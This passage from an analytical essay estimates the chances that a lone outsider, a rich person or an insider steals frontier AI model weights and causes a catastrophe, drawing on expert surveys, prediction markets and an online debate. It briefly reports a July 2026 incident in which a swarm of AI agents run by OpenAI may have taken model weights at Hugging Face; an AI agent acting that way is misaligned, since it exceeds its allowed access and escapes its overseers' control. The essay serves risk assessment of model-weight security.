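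√(0.02 × 0.20) = 0.063

The rich person then has a 4.8% chance of taking and running the model, and about a one in 21,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The lone outsider's chance of causing a catastrophe is one in 250,000, and the insider's is about one in 6,000.

This table gives the factor by which the chance of catastrophe rises when one input goes from the low to the high end of its range. The ranges are for basic security, except that the security row compares the middle figures under strong and basic security.

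| Input changed | Lone outsider | Rich person | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| Security, from strong to basic | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Use, given possession | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Catastrophe, given use | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The estimate depends far more on what a thief could do with the model than on any other input. For the rich person, compute hardly matters. For the insider, the developer's choice of security has a larger effect than the remaining doubt about whether the insider would end up with the model under basic security.

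The factor of 100 comes from the width of a guessed range, so a narrower guess would make it smaller. But for the rich person, possession would matter more only if the range spanned less than a factor of ten, and experts' own figures suggest that it shouldn't be that narrow. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. For 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly, so the pace of progress alone changes the estimate by a factor of 12.

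Those figures cover AI-related catastrophes of every kind, including accidents and the acts of governments. The total chance of a catastrophe on that scale from stolen models by 2030 therefore can't exceed them, but the chance that a particular thief who ran a stolen model would cause one could be higher. For example, if the total were 1%, there were a 10% chance that anyone ran a stolen model, and every catastrophe came from such a thief, the chance of catastrophe if someone did run one would be 10%.

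keti gave 50% for the equivalent of the last step, on the assumption of a very fast jump. With that figure in place of 0.1%, the rich person's middle estimate for catastrophe under basic security rises to 2.4% and the insider's to 8%, while the lone outsider's rises only to 0.2%. So a person can accept every other number in the table and still agree with keti about catastrophe, but only by expecting something close to the jump that keti assumed.

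The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a "catastrophe". The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave it 70%. The causes they most commonly expected were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. They ranked deliberate human use of AI as a weapon lower.

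Another panel gave far higher figures. In late 2025, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual, with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of losses as examples of a catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least 85%:

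1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

The Institute's experts gave a 25% chance that their smaller event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplied by the 62%, that gives about 16% for an event that needs only 50 deaths. The two panels may have counted losses differently, and the 18 risks surely overlap. But we would also expect this gap if experts tend to give a moderate probability to each risk on a long list. An expert panel's estimate for a catastrophe isn't much use without the exact question and the list of risks the panel was given.

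### From one attacker to many

If N people each make an independent attempt with a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the critic's few hundred people are 300, and each has a 0.01% chance of success, there is a 3% chance that at least one succeeds. That chance rises to 95% if each person's chance is 1%. With hundreds of attackers, the dispute over the 1% figure therefore looks decisive.

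But those figures require all 300 people to try. If only one in 100 of them would ever do so, the 95% falls to 3%:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)³⁰⁰ = 0.03

Being wrong about how many people would try can therefore matter as much as being wrong about their ability.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they aren't when attackers face the same few companies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developers all share a serious weakness, which would give each attacker a 10% chance of success, and that otherwise nobody can succeed. Each attacker's chance is still 1% on average, but the chance that at least one of the 300 succeeds is about 10% rather than 95%, because there is a 90% chance that they all fail.

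Shared weaknesses raise the chance that one attacker gets through a whole series of steps, but they lower the chance that somebody in a large group succeeds. An estimate that ignores them is likely to be too low for the lone attacker and too high for the group.

One theft can also make later ones harder. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee expects developers to tighten their security after a theft, so thieves might have only "one chance", although he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. Tighter security would come too late to stop the first theft, but it would reduce the number of people who later steal a model, and so the number who might cause a catastrophe with one.

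### How many people would try

It would be hard to show, as keti points out, that none of the world's eight billion people has the motivation. But anybody who has it must also be able to steal a model. Suppose that one person in a million is malicious enough to give up everything for mass destruction, which makes 8,000 people. If such people are no more common among the critic's 300 than anywhere else, the expected number among the 300 is tiny:

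300 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0003

Motive and opportunity don't arise independently, because a determined person can train, apply for a job or hire help. Some researchers also suspect that malevolent people are overrepresented among business, political and military leaders, because they seek power and are sometimes good at getting it. Even if they were 100 times as common among the 300, the expected number would be 0.03. keti's argument makes it likely that someone in the world has the motive, but it doesn't show that this person would get near the weights.

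Another commenter on keti's post doubted that the motive exists at all. Citing two essays by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* and *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the commenter argued that anyone willing to sacrifice a lot to cause suffering already has far better options than a mass shooting. Nobody seems to take those options, so the commenter saw no reason to worry about people who would misuse AI this way.

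keti answered that terrorists were the wrong comparison. Most of them want political change and might stop once they had it, whereas keti was worried about people who value harm for its own sake. keti also asked what the better options were, and got the reply that naming them could give somebody ideas. That was a responsible answer, but it leaves the main premise of the argument unsupported.

keti had a better reply as well, which was that individuals have hardly ever had the opportunity to cause destruction on a world scale, so there is little history to learn from. Even a long history without attempts would allow a fairly high rate. If nobody had tried anything of the kind in 50 years, the true rate could still be as high as 6% a year, since such a gap would then occur about one time in 20:

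0.94⁵⁰ = 0.045

At 6% a year, the chance of at least one attempt in the next ten years would be 46%. The absence of such attacks is good evidence that few people would carry one out, but not that nobody would.

The evidence on mass killers is harder for keti to answer, because keti's original example was a mass shooter. The commenter who cited the study of shooters' traumatic backgrounds and short crises also said that almost no mass shooters or serial killers have the abstract wish to do harm that keti described. keti conceded the point and regretted not having done more research. But the study was about people who attacked with guns, so it would be a poor guide to someone who never picked up a gun because they were waiting for a way to do more harm.

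The critic started with a much larger figure than any of these. The critic thought that 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would act malevolently if they had AGI. keti objected that psychopaths are usually selfish rather than cruel, and that nearly everyone who would misuse AGI would find trying to get it far too much work and risk. By then both believed that very few people would make a serious attempt.

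More people might steal a model for other reasons. Banerjee lists several motives, including selling the weights to a government, perhaps for more than $100 million, and releasing them to the public because the thief believes AI should be open. He doubts the weights are worth that much, because free models are close behind. He says he spent about an hour on the list. He considers theft by less capable attackers very unlikely unless AI makes attacking much easier than defending.

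Dean assumes that about 0.5% of employees with access to a leading American developer's secrets are leaking them to a foreign power, rising to 1% in 2026. He bases the 0.5% roughly on the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, a single wartime precedent that may not suit a private company. His 0.5% is 50 times the one in 10,000 used in the earlier example for insiders who would steal a model to do harm. People willing to betray their employer are probably far more common than people willing to commit mass murder.

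An idealist who leaks a model matters to this calculation because every malicious person then gets a copy without stealing anything. Suppose that a rich attacker has a 1% chance of taking the weights from a well-defended developer, and that there is a 5% chance that somebody else releases them first:

1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.06

The attacker's chance of possessing the model is now 6%, mostly because someone else with better intentions might leak it publicly. The developer would then know what had happened and everyone else would have the model too, so the attacker would have less of an advantage than if they had stolen it secretly.

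### What forecasters have predicted

Published forecasts offer a rough check on the table, although none of those below is about a theft by one person. The closest is *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. In May 2026, the market price implied a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose by the end of the year that hackers had stolen a proprietary model's weights.

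The 41% includes theft by states, which are the most capable attackers, so an individual's share should be much smaller. But it counts only thefts that the company discovers and makes public. The market is also small, so a few enthusiastic bettors can move the price. No such theft appears to have become public by November, so 41% now looks too high, though a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong.

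Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that collects predictions without betting, gave lower figures to narrower questions. In September 2026, 14 of them gave a 7% chance that it would be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face took any of OpenAI's weights. The swarm consisted of AI agents that OpenAI was running, so this forecast is weak evidence about a human thief's chances.

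An older Metaculus question, *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), was about Meta's OPT-175B. The 57 forecasters gave a median probability of 1% to a leak or hack in the remaining eight months of 2022, and neither happened. But in March 2023, about two months after the question closed, somebody put the weights of another Meta model, LLaMA, online. A low probability for one named model over a few months is compatible with a much higher one for all the leading models over several years.

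Dean also reports an anonymous poll of security professionals at AI security workshops, who strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. A state has far greater means than any individual. In Dean's scenario, China succeeds early in 2027. He thinks even a fairly amateur attempt might be enough to steal algorithmic insights, as opposed to weights.

Comparing the market price with the table requires a guess at the share that individuals account for. If they accounted for a tenth of Manifold's 41%, their part would be about 4%. In the middle of the table's range, one rich person making one serious attempt on a developer with basic security has a 6% chance of possession. A single such attempt would therefore more than account for the individuals' part of the price.

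Several attempts a year would be harder to reconcile with the record. If five rich people each made a serious attempt every year, independently and at 6.3% each, there would be a 28% chance of at least one theft in any given year:

1 − 0.937⁵ = 0.28

Over three years that rises to about 62%. No such theft has been publicly confirmed, so either very few rich people have tried, or the table overstates their chances, or at least one has succeeded and nobody has announced it.
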